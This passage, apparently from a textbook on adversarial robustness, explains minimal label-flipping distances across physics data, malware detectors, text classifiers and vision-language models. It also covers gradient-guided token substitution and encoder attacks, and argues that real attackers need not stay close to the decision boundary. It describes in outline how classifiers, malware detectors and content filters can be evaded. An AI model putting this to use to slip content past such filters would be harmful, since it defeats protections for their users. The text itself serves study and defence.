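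Flek and colleagues multiply all the uncertainties by a factor s and record the value at which the label flips. If the label flips only when s is far above 1, changing it requires changes much larger than the measurement errors, so the label is robust. If it flips at s = 1 or below, ordinary measurement error might be enough to change it. In a test on MNIST, about 80% of the digits that the network had misclassified received the correct label after the attack, so the smallest change that flips a wrong label often corrects it.

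Malware detectors often describe a program as a list of zeros and ones, each recording whether the program requests a certain permission or calls a certain function. Removing a permission or call may stop the program from working, so searches are commonly allowed only to turn zeros into ones. The size of a change is the number of additions. If the "malicious" class leads by 2.5 and the available additions would change this lead by −1.2, −0.9, −0.6 and +0.4, the smallest successful change adds the first three. If no addition can ever lower the lead, the distance to a label change is infinite, however small the lead is.

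The rule also keeps the true label the same, because a malicious program with an extra, unused permission does the same damage as before. With images, the limit on the perturbation's size has to do this, but here the size measures only how much the program has to change.

Text is harder because it has no arbitrarily small changes. A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and represents each token by a vector called an embedding. The network has a gradient with respect to this vector, but a slightly shifted embedding usually belongs to no token. Searches therefore count replaced, inserted or deleted tokens and use the gradient to decide which changes to try. If G is the gradient of the margin with respect to the embedding at one position, replacing token a with token b should change the margin by about

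G·(e_b − e_a),

where e_a and e_b are the embeddings of the two tokens. This estimate can be badly wrong because the embeddings may be far apart, so the search runs the network on the most promising candidates and keeps one that really lowers the margin. Trying everything soon becomes impossible. With 20 tokens and a vocabulary of 50,000, there are about a million single replacements but 475 billion ways to replace two tokens.

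The number of edits is a poor measure of how much a text's meaning changes. Inserting "not" into "the film was good" reverses the review's true label, but misspelling "film" doesn't, though each is a single edit. Tramèr and colleagues mention a study in which Kaushik and colleagues asked people to alter the meaning of documents with minimal changes. A classifier should change its output after such edits.

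Image-language models raise a different difficulty because they output free text instead of choosing from a fixed list of labels. The norms still apply, since the image still consists of numbers. *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (2026) describes attacks on four open models through the vision encoder, the part that turns an image into vectors for the language model. The targeted attacks use another image as the target instead of a label. The untargeted attacks are meant to disrupt the model's interpretation of the original image.

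Such an attack succeeds when two descriptions differ by more than a threshold that someone has to choose. Asking the model to pick from a fixed list of answers restores the class scores and the decision boundary, but the boundary then also depends on how the question is worded.

### Attackers need not stay close

The search for the smallest change is a poor model of many real attacks. Gilmer and colleagues argue in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) that attackers seldom need an invisible change. Someone trying to get a banned picture past a filter can crop it, recolour it or start with a different picture. Biggio and Roli argue in *Wild Patterns* (2018) that a sensible attacker would try to make the classifier as confident as possible in the wrong label, instead of stopping at the decision boundary.

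In the toy classifier, the minimal perturbation ends at the tie between A and B, the point (0.45, 0.45), where B has a probability of only 0.37. Extending the perturbation in the same direction to a length of 0.5 raises B's probability to 0.45. A longer perturbation also helps an attacker who doesn't know the exact network. Szegedy and colleagues found that stretched perturbations fool a second network far more often than minimal ones.

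These are good reasons not to treat the boundary distance as a measure of security. A large l2 distance doesn't protect against rotations, which can be easy to carry out even though they move the input very far in l2, and a short distance doesn't mean that anyone has a reason to exploit it.

The distance from an input to the nearest point that the classifier labels differently depends only on the function, the input and the norm, so it involves no assumption about attackers. Any perturbation that changes the label must be at least that long, whether it comes from an attacker or a faulty sensor. A proved lower bound on this distance therefore rules out every label change within that radius, including those that would be confident errors.

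The distance is also useful when there is no attacker. Flek and colleagues worry that simulated training data may misrepresent the detector in subtle ways, so that a network learns features that real events don't have. If a neutrino event's label flips when the measurements change by less than their uncertainties, physicists have reason to doubt the label.
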